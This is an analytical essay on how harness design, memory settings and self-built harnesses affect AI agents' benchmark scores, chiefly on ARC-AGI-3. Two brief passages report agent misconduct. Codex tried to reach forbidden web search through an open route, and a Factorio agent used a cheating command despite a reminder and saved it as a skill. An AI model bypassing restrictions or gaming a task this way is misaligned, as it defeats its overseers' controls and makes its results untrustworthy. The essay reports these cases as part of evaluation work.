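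The agents were supposed to have no web search, but in 15 of 8,424 task runs Codex tried to search the web through a route the experiment had left open. Rodionov dropped all five complete runs in which this happened. This was a sensible precaution, but it reversed the sign of two of the 16 comparisons. Including the dropped runs would change the +0.9 for Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.5 at xhigh to −0.4, and the −0.2 for labyrinths after tutorials to +0.4.

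### Better control or more computing

Stop-and-report also used more computing than Baseline, by 2–52% on ARC-AGI-3 and 7–40% in AGI Maze. Rodionov measured this in "cost tokens", calculated as

$$C=10^{-6}\left(N_{\text{output}}+\frac{N_{\text{new input}}}{6}+\frac{N_{\text{cached input}}}{60}\right)$$

where $N$ is a number of tokens and cached input is text that the service has recently processed. A million tokens of output therefore cost as much as six million of new input or 60 million of cached input. The weights roughly follow the usual pattern of prices, but the result isn't a price in dollars, and it takes no account of differences in price between models.

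The extra computing makes it hard to say why the instruction helped. Codex may have abandoned bad ideas sooner because it stopped to reconsider. It may also have just done more thinking, and writing a report about a difficulty is a way of thinking about it. Or the extra computing may be a result of success, since an agent that reaches level five plays more of the game than one stuck on level two. Rodionov acknowledges that the experiments can't separate these explanations. A tester could separate them by adding a third version in which the script interrupts Codex equally often, but at random moments. If that version gained just as much, the reports of difficulty wouldn't be the cause.

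In a second experiment, the script reset the level after a failed ARC-AGI-3 attempt so that Codex could try again. Previously, Codex was instructed in the description to reset the level itself after a failure and to avoid resetting at other times. In the new prompt, it was not allowed to reset. This change makes the harness slightly custom, because the script has to recognise the end of an ARC game.

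| Model and reasoning level | Gain over Stop-and-report (points) | Cost, Stop-and-report | Cost with scripted reset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, high | 11.1 | 14.2 | 42.2 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 9.1 | 20.2 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 7.3 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 2.4 | 18.0 | 18.9 |

Codex received no new information about the games, yet its scores rose in every row. With GPT-5.5, the cost doubled or tripled, so the agent may have done better mostly because it kept playing. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh, which gained 7.3 points with 11% more computing.

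In the third experiment, the agent practiced on seven tutorial mazes, with the whole map visible, before each labyrinth. With GPT-5.5, both versions of the agent scored 2.4 to 8.5 points lower after the tutorials. With GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh, both gained a little over two points. At max, Baseline lost 1.3 points and Stop-and-report gained 1.4. The tutorials also raised Baseline's usage at max from 8.3 to 28.0 million cost tokens.

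Rodionov doesn't establish why practice hurt the older model, but the result shows that more preparation, which adds to the integration cost, doesn't always help. A company might spend weeks writing examples and instructions for its warehouse program and end up with a worse agent, so it should test the agent without them first.

### The gap in points and as a share of what is missing

The custom harness in Rodionov's comparison is an agent from an earlier study of ARC-AGI-3. It stores observations by level and attempt, uses a script to handle resets, and requires Codex to keep a written explanation of how the game works. It contains no rules or solutions for particular games. The general agent could organise its work in the same way, and its prompt encourages it to reorganise its records if that would help, but it isn't required to.

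The next table compares this custom agent with Stop-and-report, the better of the two general agents. The shortfall is how far Stop-and-report scored below 100%, and the last column divides the gap by the shortfall. All differences use unrounded scores.

| Model and reasoning level | General agent | Custom agent | Gap (points) | Shortfall (points) | Gap as share of shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
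| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 53.2% | 18.3 | 65.1 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 52.4% | 71.1% | 18.8 | 47.6 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 77.3% | 92.2% | 14.9 | 22.7 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 91.0% | 97.9% | 6.9 | 9.0 | 76% |

As the models get stronger, the custom harness adds fewer points but closes a larger share of what the general agent still misses. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If $u_G$ and $u_C$ are the shortfalls of the general and custom agents, then

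$$\text{gap}=u_G-u_C,\qquad \text{share}=1-\frac{u_C}{u_G}$$

From the first row to the last, the general agent's shortfall fell from 65.1 points to 9.0, about a seventh of its original size. The custom agent's fell from 46.8 to 2.1, less than a twentieth. The gap between their scores had to shrink as both approached 100%, but the custom agent's shortfall shrank faster in proportion, so its advantage grew when measured as a ratio of shortfalls.

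Which column is more useful depends on the purpose. Suppose the two scores in the last row were success rates for 1,000 warehouse orders. (RHAE isn't a success rate, since it also deducts for wasted actions.) The general agent would get about 90 orders wrong and the custom agent about 21. A manager who can tolerate a few dozen mistakes would see a modest improvement of seven percentage points, while one who has to pay for each mistake would see that the custom harness prevents three-quarters of them.

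Once the general agent had reached 91.0%, no harness could have added more than 9.0 points, so the fall to 6.9 points doesn't show that stronger models need custom harnesses less, though that may be true. On a harder set of games, the same model might score 50% and the gap might widen again.

The rise to 76% doesn't show that strong models need more help either, because the kind of failure behind the shortfall has changed. With GPT-5.5 at high reasoning, the general agent left 17 or 18 of the 25 games unfinished in each run. With GPT-5.6 Sol at max, it left two unfinished in two of its runs and none in the third. That third run still scored only 93.2%, because the agent used more actions than the human baseline on some levels. Better record-keeping and fewer needless resets may be especially good at reducing those extra actions.

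The difference in share between the first and last rows is larger than the variation between runs. Using each of the general agent's runs in place of the average gives a share of 26% to 30% in the first row and 68% to 83% in the last. The difference between gaps of 18.3 and 18.8 points is far too small to interpret. The four rows come from only two models at two reasoning levels each, so they don't show how AI has progressed over time.

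The scripted reset alone recovered 60% of the gap in the first row, about half in the middle two and 34% in the last. Rodionov didn't test the custom agent's other features separately, so we don't know which of them account for the rest. The custom agent also used more computing than the general agent, but that difference shrank too, from 4.5 times as much in the first row to 1.5 times in the last.

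Changing the model mattered more than changing the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol in the general agent scored 77.3% at xhigh, while GPT-5.5 in the custom agent scored 71.1% and used nearly four times as many cost tokens. A team that had spent months on a custom harness for GPT-5.5 could have scored higher by waiting for the next model. It would have scored higher still by moving its harness to that model, if the harness still worked.

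These results support only the conclusion that, in 25 public games, a custom harness still helped the strongest model tested. Rodionov ran the custom agent only in those games, and had studied ARC-AGI-3 before designing the agent. The results correspond only to the first column of the invented table at the start of this section. The custom agent might keep its whole advantage in hidden ARC games, or lose some of it.

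### How general is the general agent?

The specialisation gap also depends on which environment-agnostic agent the tester chooses for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the same 25 public games ranged from 13.3% to 97.9% across several harnesses.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Who ran it | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| ARC Prize's official harness | OpenAI's comparison | 13.3% |
| The same task with two memory settings changed | OpenAI | 38.3% |
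| Baseline | Rodionov | 89.6% |
| Stop-and-report | Rodionov | 91.0% |
| Stop-and-report with scripted reset | Rodionov | 93.3% |
| ARC-specific agent | Rodionov | 97.9% |

The custom harness adds 84.6 points if the official harness represents the general agent, and 6.9 points if Stop-and-report does. Most of the improvement came from steps that the people who took them consider general.

The largest step, from 38.3% to 89.6%, combines several changes that nobody has tested separately. Rodionov's agent can write programs and keep files, which are general abilities. But it also receives a detailed description of ARC-AGI-3, which explains, for example, that later levels usually build on earlier ones, that the same actions always have the same results, and that the first four buttons are commonly up, down, left and right. ARC's own prompt says little more than that this is a game and the goal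 is to win. Rodionov's agent also comes with a program for turning the grid into a picture, and it is allowed 1,500 actions per level, while official tests stop at five times the human baseline.

Rodionov treats this description as part of the environment, so the help it gives doesn't count towards the specialisation gap. To find out how much the description helps, a tester could give the same agent only ARC's short prompt, and could also give the long description to a model without the programming tools.

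### The two settings that tripled a score

The increase from 13.3% to 38.3% started a dispute about what makes a harness fair. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored below 1%. OpenAI's staff did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems.

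The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but without the reasoning behind them, it had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model eventually lost the record of its early moves.

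OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking from one action to the next. Compaction summarizes a conversation when it gets too long, instead of cutting off its beginning. Together, they raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each setting, so it isn't clear which one helped more.

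OpenAI argues that a test without these settings measures a setup its customers don't use. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so removing that reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation. The argument is sound, although OpenAI benefits from a higher score and its post advises developers to use its newer programming interface. With the settings on, the model used far fewer tokens because it no longer had to repeat so much work, which supports the argument.

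ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness so that every model would face the same conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in April that its official scores would use no harness, because future AGI systems "will not need task-specific external handholding". This was a good reason to exclude instructions about the games, but the test still needed software to send the prompt, carry the model's replies forward and determine which earlier messages to keep. That software is a harness too, and whether it deletes or summarises old messages is a design choice.

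### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features the model's maker designed for managing context. For OpenAI, these features preserve private reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of results for the semi-private games.

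| Reasoning level | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Difference (points) | Standard: cost | Adapter: cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
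| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% takes the best score from each column. When both harnesses ran at the max reasoning level, the adapter added 35.9 points and cut the cost by a third. At the low level, it added 80.5 points. Astra's score depended heavily on the reasoning level with the Standard harness but was nearly the same at every level with the adapter.

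In the top row, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter. If Astra did no private reasoning at that level, the adapter had none to preserve, so the gain presumably came from some other difference, such as a fuller record of the game. ARC Prize hasn't tested the parts of the adapter separately.

The two scores are useful for different questions. The Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare different companies' models through one interface, and it requires a model to record anything it will need later in notes that people can read. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The adapter is better for estimating how well a model would perform for a developer who uses it as its maker intended.

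The adapter also seems fairer for comparisons with people. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says the organisation tries to give humans and AI systems the same testing procedure. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what she was thinking one move ago, and nobody would erase that memory to make the test more uniform. But this argument doesn't justify harnesses that let a model write and run programs, because ARC's human players had no way to do so.

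TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Astra's score came from the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. The fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models. Astra scored 62.7% on it, which is still a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

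TNW's headline, by contrast, overstates the adapter's contribution. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it the same two kinds of memory, although that was on the public games rather than the semi-private ones. Astra needed both the stronger model and the better handling of memory to score near 100%.

Both of Astra's scores come from general harnesses, one of which suits the model much better, so the difference between the scores isn't a specialisation gap either. OpenAI didn't write its context-management features for ARC games, and the same settings would work in a web shop or a terminal.

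### ARC's rule and a harder case

In July, François Chollet distinguished fair from unfair help on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out any harness built specially for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any API user could turn on. He recognised that companies would then have different advantages, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

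The rule handles the clear cases well. Compaction and retained reasoning pass because OpenAI already used them in its products. A script with built-in instructions for when to reset an ARC game fails. So does the "Human Intelligence Harness", which ARC built to show how much could be achieved using people's knowledge. It scored 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

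The effect of a harness from Duke University is harder to judge. Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it in a variant of the game TR87, but it scored 0% both times in another game, BP35.

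The Foundation concluded from this that the format of the games wasn't preventing the model from playing, and the 97.1% result supports that. It also concluded that such harnesses' performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. These two results don't show that, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, and the harness transferred almost perfectly to one and not at all to the other. The same team's agent has a self-reported score of 50.2% across the public games, which also suggests that it works in some games but not others.

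Astra's adapter raised its average over 55 hidden games to nearly 100%, while the Duke harness could enable a model to solve one game and make no difference in another. An average would hide such differences between games, so testers should publish the score for each environment. But the two experiments used very different models, and Opus 4.6 might have failed at BP35 in any harness.

The Duke harness may not be a custom one. Its main feature lets the model write Python programs to search its own record of past moves, which could be just as useful in accounting software. It fails Chollet's rule because it was made for ARC, though it may contain nothing specific to ARC. Rodionov's Stop-and-report instruction has the same problem. It came from experiments with ARC-AGI-3, so a strict reading of the rule would exclude it, but it doesn't mention games and it improved scores in the labyrinths.

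It is better to judge a harness by whether it helps in other environments than by why somebody built it. A tester could run the Duke harness on Terminal-Bench and a few office programs. If it beat a plain harness there too, she should treat it as a general improvement, whatever its builders intended. Asking why it was built is still convenient, because an outsider can often check whether a feature existed before the benchmark did.

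Companies can also move harness features into the service that runs the model. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best general ideas to end up there, and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outsiders first applied to GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into o1. The Foundation can choose not to provide tools in its tests, but it can't see whether a company's service uses its own. A result listed under a model's name may therefore already include the effect of some harness, and in that case testers can compare only the complete services that companies sell.

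### What a score should come with

A reader can interpret an agent's score only if the report includes certain details. The examples show how much each detail can matter.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning level | Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on one harness, depending on the level. |
| Every harness setting, including memory and tools | Two memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3%. |
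| Which environments the harness's designers had seen | The Duke team had worked with three of the 25 public games. |
| All instructions and files about the environment | Rodionov's agents received an explanation of the usual controls. |
| Which set of environments, and the limit on actions | With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. |
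| Number of runs, and any that the tester left out | Three runs of Baseline with GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh scored 69.0%, 76.9% and 66.5% on ARC-AGI-3. |
| Computing cost and human work | Rodionov's custom agent used up to 4.5 times as many cost tokens as the general one. |
| Changes to a published score | OpenAI's figure for Astra was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the live post. |

Those three Baseline runs differed by more than ten points, although the agent, model and games were the same. ARC Prize reports a single run for each configuration, so small differences between its scores, such as the 1.3 points between Astra's 98.6% at max and 99.9% at high, may also be due to chance.

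In other respects, its policy sets a good example. ARC Prize publishes the configuration and a replay of each game, declares any tools, and calculates costs from retail prices. Two details still need clarifying. The policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more. It also describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, while the technical report describes them as easier. Until ARC Prize resolves this contradiction, comparisons between one model's public score and another's semi-private score are unreliable.

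Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a score, since they may still be changing the model or the grading shortly before launch. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggests, according to TNW, that they should have to say what changed. Astra's two scores may simply reflect different reasoning settings, since 98.6% matches ARC Prize's result at max reasoning and the later figure is close to its result at high. A short label would have made this clear: "GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning, Provider Adapter, semi-private games, one run, $18,817: 99.9%."

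## When the model builds its own harness

A language model can write a harness itself, so engineers don't have to write every one. In a Kaggle chess competition between AI models, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. People often write code to block such moves, but in *AutoHarness* Gemini wrote the code itself. After a few rounds of feedback from the games, its code prevented every illegal move in 145 games.

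When a model builds its own harness for a new game, writing, testing and revising the code takes computing power, and somebody still has to connect the model to the game. A tester who counted only engineers' hours would leave out the computing and might conclude that the connection costs almost nothing.

### Computing in place of hours

The cost of environment $i$ now has three parts:

$$c_i=w h_i+b_i+m_i r_i$$

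Here $h_i$ is the number of hours of human work, $w$ is the hourly wage, $b_i$ is the cost of the computing used to build and revise the harness, and $r_i$ is the computing cost of each of the $m_i$ tasks the agent then does.

Suppose engineers spend 120 hours on a harness for the warehouse program, at $100 an hour, and each order then costs $1 of computing. A model could build its own harness with 10 hours of supervision and $800 of computing, but each order would then cost $2. The self-built harness is cheaper in total until it has handled 10,200 orders. If the model wrote a program that handled routine orders without calling the model, the cost per order, $r_i$, might fall below $1, in which case the self-built harness would always be cheaper.

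A tester therefore has to record the human input, the computing cost, the number of revisions and the performance on held-out tasks or environments. Human input is the easiest to miss. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) points out that the model proposing the changes usually works inside a fixed harness that people designed. The tester should also record which model built the harness, because when a stronger agent helps a weaker one, its skill contributes to the weaker agent's score. *Self-Harness* (2026) distinguishes this case from agents that improve their own harness.

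Revisions matter because each one is another chance to fit the practice environments. If a team builds ten harnesses and publishes the best, the compute used to build the other nine also belongs in $b_i$, and the team mustn't use the held-out scores to pick the best one.

An agent that writes its own harness can still be environment-agnostic, as long as it writes anything specific to an environment only after it arrives there.

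### Twenty-seven lineages on ARC-AGI-3

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested nine combinations of model and reasoning level. Each model worked in OpenCode, a general coding harness that never changed. The model received a prompt, the rules of ARC-AGI-3, software for connecting to the games and calling the model, and a price list, but no solver or game-specific rules.

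The researchers' software tried each new harness on two games, and if the harness didn't run, the model had up to ten chances to repair it. The harness then played five development games. The model received the scores, costs and records of play, and could revise any of the harness's code. This revision step happened twice, with no human edits or advice. All three versions also played 20 other public games, but the model never received those results.

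Each combination did this three times, producing 27 lineages, each with a harness and its two revisions. The table gives average RHAE scores and computing costs on the 20 held-out games. The approximate figures for GPT-6 Astra's first score and its costs follow from the study's overall averages.

| Model and reasoning level | First score | Final score | Range of final scores | First cost per game ($) | Final cost per game ($) |
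|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 82.9% | 94.4% | 92.6–97.6% | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 42.0% | 41.9% | 22.0–54.0% | 27.3 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 31.3% | 39.9% | 36.4–46.8% | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26.2% | 28.6% | 12.7–53.6% | 15.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21.1% | 23.8% | 13.8–31.6% | 13.9 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 11.7% | 15.4% | 2.5–26.5% | 3.9 | 5.5 |
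| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4.2% | 0.7% | 0.5–1.0% | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.3–1.9% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1–0.8% | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but only 2.8 on the held-out games, so the transfer ratio $R$ is about 0.33. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average gain could be zero. Fifteen lineages improved and twelve got worse. Without Astra, the average gain was 1.7 points.

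Chance explains some of the variation. One unchanged harness scored between 43.4% and 55.4% across ten evaluations. But when Lehmann and Vahdati replayed the first and final versions of two Sol lineages three times each, they again found a large gain in one (31 points on average) and a large loss in the other (17 points). Some revisions therefore do change performance substantially, for better or worse.

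In the lineage that improved, three development games had hit the harness's own limit of 100 decisions. Sol raised the limit to 120 and added better memory and object descriptions, and the held-out score rose from 29.2% to 53.6% at the same cost per game. In a different lineage, Sol replaced a continuous conversation with separate calls and a short notebook. By the final version, the cost per game had fallen from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score had halved from 44.0% to 22.0%. Sol may have recreated the memory problem that OpenAI found in ARC's official harness, though other parts of the code changed too.

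A falling cost is poor evidence that a harness has improved. Of the 27 final harnesses, 18 were cheaper to run than their first versions, but only five of those 18 had also gained more than five points.

The models also changed their harnesses too readily. They could have kept the previous version, but all 54 revisions altered at least 84 lines. Keeping whichever version did best on the development games would have raised the average held-out gain to 4.5 points and cut the number of lineages that got worse from twelve to five. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a fresh test. Engineers make similar mistakes. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) reports that across dozens of releases of human-maintained harnesses, manual tuning often stalled or made earlier tasks fail.

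Writing, repairing and trying out the harnesses cost at least $74 per lineage, and the development games that supplied feedback for the revisions added roughly $85. Together, these cost less than two hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Most of the experiment's $18,129 went on playing games to measure the results. These figures exclude the researchers' work on the connections, instructions and checks, which all 27 lineages shared.

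The models' harnesses also performed much worse than one built by people. Tycho, which Lehmann and Vahdati developed with a colleague, scored 100% on every public game with Opus 5 at xhigh, while the harnesses Opus built itself averaged 39.9%. The prompt told the models to use computing economically, which may explain part of the gap. Opus's harnesses called the model about 18 times per game, while Tycho called it about 600 times. Tycho's developers had also used all 25 public games to choose between versions, so none of them was a held-out test for Tycho.

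To find out whether low scores came from bad harnesses or bad play, Lehmann and Vahdati had some models play through harnesses that other models had built. Terra and Luna scored only one to six points higher with Sol's harnesses than with their own, so poor play was holding them back. Sol scored only one or two points higher than Sonnet in Sonnet's harnesses, but about 25 points higher in its own, so Sonnet's harnesses were bad for any player.

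### A better harness or more attempts?

Revising a harness usually involves attempting the tasks many times, and an agent will solve more tasks with five attempts than with one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of revising the harness from the effect of extra attempts by giving four methods the same budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the last column, the agent could use each task's tests to check its work, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

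| Method | How it uses the five attempts | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Initial harness | Makes only one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | Independent attempts, same harness | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | Each attempt builds on the last, same harness | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | Revises one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | Revises a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

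With tests, the score rose from 67.6% to 79.0% with harness evolution, but five attempts with the original harness reached 82.0%. Repeated attempts could therefore account for the whole gain. With only one attempt per task, the evolved harness averaged 69.7%.

The benefit disappeared on new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose between them using ten more, and tested the selected harnesses on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Each of the 34 tasks is worth about three percentage points, so the test could have missed a small gain.

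Wang and colleagues suggest that a harness can do little to improve results on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found something similar in machine-learning engineering, where no published harness significantly beat a plain agent session with the strongest models.

Revising the harness did help in long games. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% when it refined its play in a fixed harness and 77.5% when it could also write memories, skills and tools for each game. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 21.1% and 38.2%. In the game TR87, Terra's score rose from 11.8% to 100%. The gains were smaller in five strategy and simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, at 6.4 points for Opus and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

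Both methods had the same limit of 2,000 actions in ARC-AGI-3, but writing a tool takes computation without using up an action, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. The agents also started from VISTA, a human-designed harness, with its memory updates turned off. They revised the harness for the game they were playing, whereas Lehmann and Vahdati's models had to prepare for games they hadn't seen. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other.

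*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found gains on new tasks outside games. Models improved a simple harness using 160 tasks, and a fixed model then used the improved harness to attempt 448 new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's revisions raised the score from 29.7% to 46.3%, close to the 47.5% achieved with a set of human-designed harnesses. These revisions cost over $500 in computing, while GLM-5.2 reached 43.5% for under $40.

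A company would probably see smaller gains than these, because Huang and colleagues selected tasks that respond to changes in the harness. About four-fifths of Sol's overall gain came from search tasks, for which it built the missing web tools. Sol also beat the human design on general tasks, but only by 59.4% to 56.3%, or two tasks out of 64. Its harness works partly by recognising the kind of task and choosing a matching set of prompts and tools. This worked well on the new tasks because they came from the same five benchmarks as the old ones, but the harness might have no matching set for tasks from a sixth benchmark.

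### Revising the harness during play

In 2025, people watched Gemini play Pokémon on a livestream and rewrote its harness when it got stuck. With their help, it completed three Pokémon games. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated the rewriting. At regular intervals, a separate call to the same model checks the recent play for problems such as walking in circles, then edits the prompt, the memory, a library of reusable programs and a set of specialised helpers. The game continues without a restart.

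In Pokémon Red and Emerald, the self-built harness closed more than half of the gap in button presses between a minimal harness and one that experts had built with a route finder, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. The expert harness kept its advantage in long battles and in gyms with a lot of dialogue. People had also supplied the self-built harness with a text map of the squares near the player.

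The benefit of self-revision depended on the model. In Emerald, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached all the milestones for a median of $130 when it revised its own harness, compared with 98% for $215 in the minimal harness. The weaker Flash-Lite reached 20% of the milestones in the minimal harness but at most 13% when it revised its own. A company with a cheap model might therefore get better results with self-revision turned off.

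Karten describes a later version of Continual Harness that scored 20.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games for $774. Hermes, another harness that can save skills, scored 8.3% for $5,674 with the same model. Saved programs produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions, while Hermes repeatedly wrote similar programs and discarded them. The cost comparison is a little unfair to Hermes, because Continual Harness stopped after five times the human number of actions on a level and Hermes could continue far longer. Hermes completed more levels, 70 to 64, but took 15 times as many actions as people on average, and a level finished that slowly scores less than half a percent.

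*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95.5%. The paper compares this score with published results rather than matched runs, so the increase doesn't isolate the harness's contribution. It also reports a worrying failure in the factory-building game Factorio, where an agent found a command that put resources directly into its machines, used it despite a reminder not to cheat, and saved the trick as a reusable skill. Testers should therefore read the saved programs as well as the scores.

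GPT-6 Astra writes more elaborate tools. ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run its own code, and saw it write parsers, planners and search programs for each game, and sometimes a small library. In TU93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict patrols. It wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

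Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games without such tools, but that run cost about $342 per game. The harnesses Astra built for Lehmann and Vahdati averaged 94.4% on public games for about $12 per game. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but it suggests that self-built harnesses may mainly reduce computing costs for the strongest models. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

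### Adaptation or search

A new employee who makes a spreadsheet to track returns is adapting to the job, and nobody would call the spreadsheet outside help. If the tools a model builds are like that spreadsheet, a general system ought to build them, and a tester should give it full credit. But the model may just be trying things until something scores well, in which case a company could get the same result by paying for more attempts.

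One way to tell adaptation from search is to ask whether an agent's attempts leave it with something useful for later. Heavy use of computing doesn't settle the question, because people also learn by trial and error. Within a single game, the attempts often do leave something useful. Astra's patrol program and Continual Harness's saved skills look like adaptation, and Wang and colleagues found large gains within a single game. The evidence is much weaker for revisions meant to help with new tasks or games. On Terminal-Bench these revisions look like search, and in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment about two-thirds of the average development gain didn't carry over.

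Several experiments would separate the two readings more clearly.

| Experiment | Expected result if it is adaptation | Expected result if it is search |
|---|---|---|
| Give a plain agent the same money for extra attempts | It stays behind | It catches up |
| Freeze the self-built harness and set new tasks in the same environment | The gain remains | The gain disappears |
| Halfway through a game, swap the saved tools for another game's | The agent does worse | Little changes |
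| Repeat the test in office software, with few chances to see a score | The agent still improves | It improves only where it can make many scored attempts |

The office test matters most for generality. A game shows the agent whether it has finished a level, and the agent can usually try again. In a warehouse program, a wrong order may go unnoticed for weeks, so an agent that improves only by making many scored attempts would have little feedback to learn from.

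Results vary so much between lineages that testers will need many repetitions. Lehmann and Vahdati estimate that reliably detecting an average held-out gain of three points would take 126 lineages and cost about $85,000.

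## Reading the trend over time

A breadth of 60% or a specialisation gap of seven points describes agents at one moment. To find out whether agents are becoming more general, a tester has to repeat the same measurement each year. Between measurements, companies replace the models, engineers rewrite the harnesses, and benchmark designers often replace the tests.

### What to record each year

The most direct way to track the trend is to count the environments an agent passes each year when nobody edits its harness between environments. The model may change from one year to the next. If agents are becoming more general, the count should rise in several genres at once. It would also rise if companies had trained the newer models on the environments in the count. A tester can check for this by building new environments after both agents exist, then running last year's agent and this year's on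 them. If the new agent leads by 12 environments out of 40 in the old set but by only 2 in the new set, most of its apparent progress came from familiarity with the old environments.

The human hours needed to connect an agent to a new environment, at a fixed level of performance, should fall as agents need fewer tools and instructions. But the hours would also fall if more programs came with MCP servers, or if engineers used better coding assistants to write the same adapters. To rule out these other causes, similar engineers can use this year's assistants to connect both last year's agent and this year's to the same program. If connecting the old agent takes 60 hours and connecting the new one takes 50, the new agent saves only ten hours, even if last year's average was 120.

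The specialisation gap should shrink as general agents learn to do for themselves what custom harnesses did for them. It also shrinks when both agents' scores approach 100%, or when engineers stop improving the custom harnesses. A tester can guard against the first by using environments hard enough that the general agent scores around 50%, and against the second by giving the engineers the same number of hours every year.

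As AI systems become more general, they should take less time after an environment's release to reach human-level performance in it without custom work. "Human level" could mean the median score of people trying the environment for the first time. Fame also shortens this time, because developers put much more work into a test with a large prize than into an obscure one. To check for this effect, a tester can compare famous tests with similar unpublicised ones.

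In this series, the average time agents took to pass a test will also tend to be shorter for newer tests, even if agents have not become faster at passing them, because the average leaves out tests that no agent has passed yet. If a test came out in January 2026 and agents have already passed it, they must have taken less than a year, whereas they could have taken six years to pass one from 2020. A safer measure is the share of each year's new tests that agents passed within twelve months.

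### ARC scores by harness

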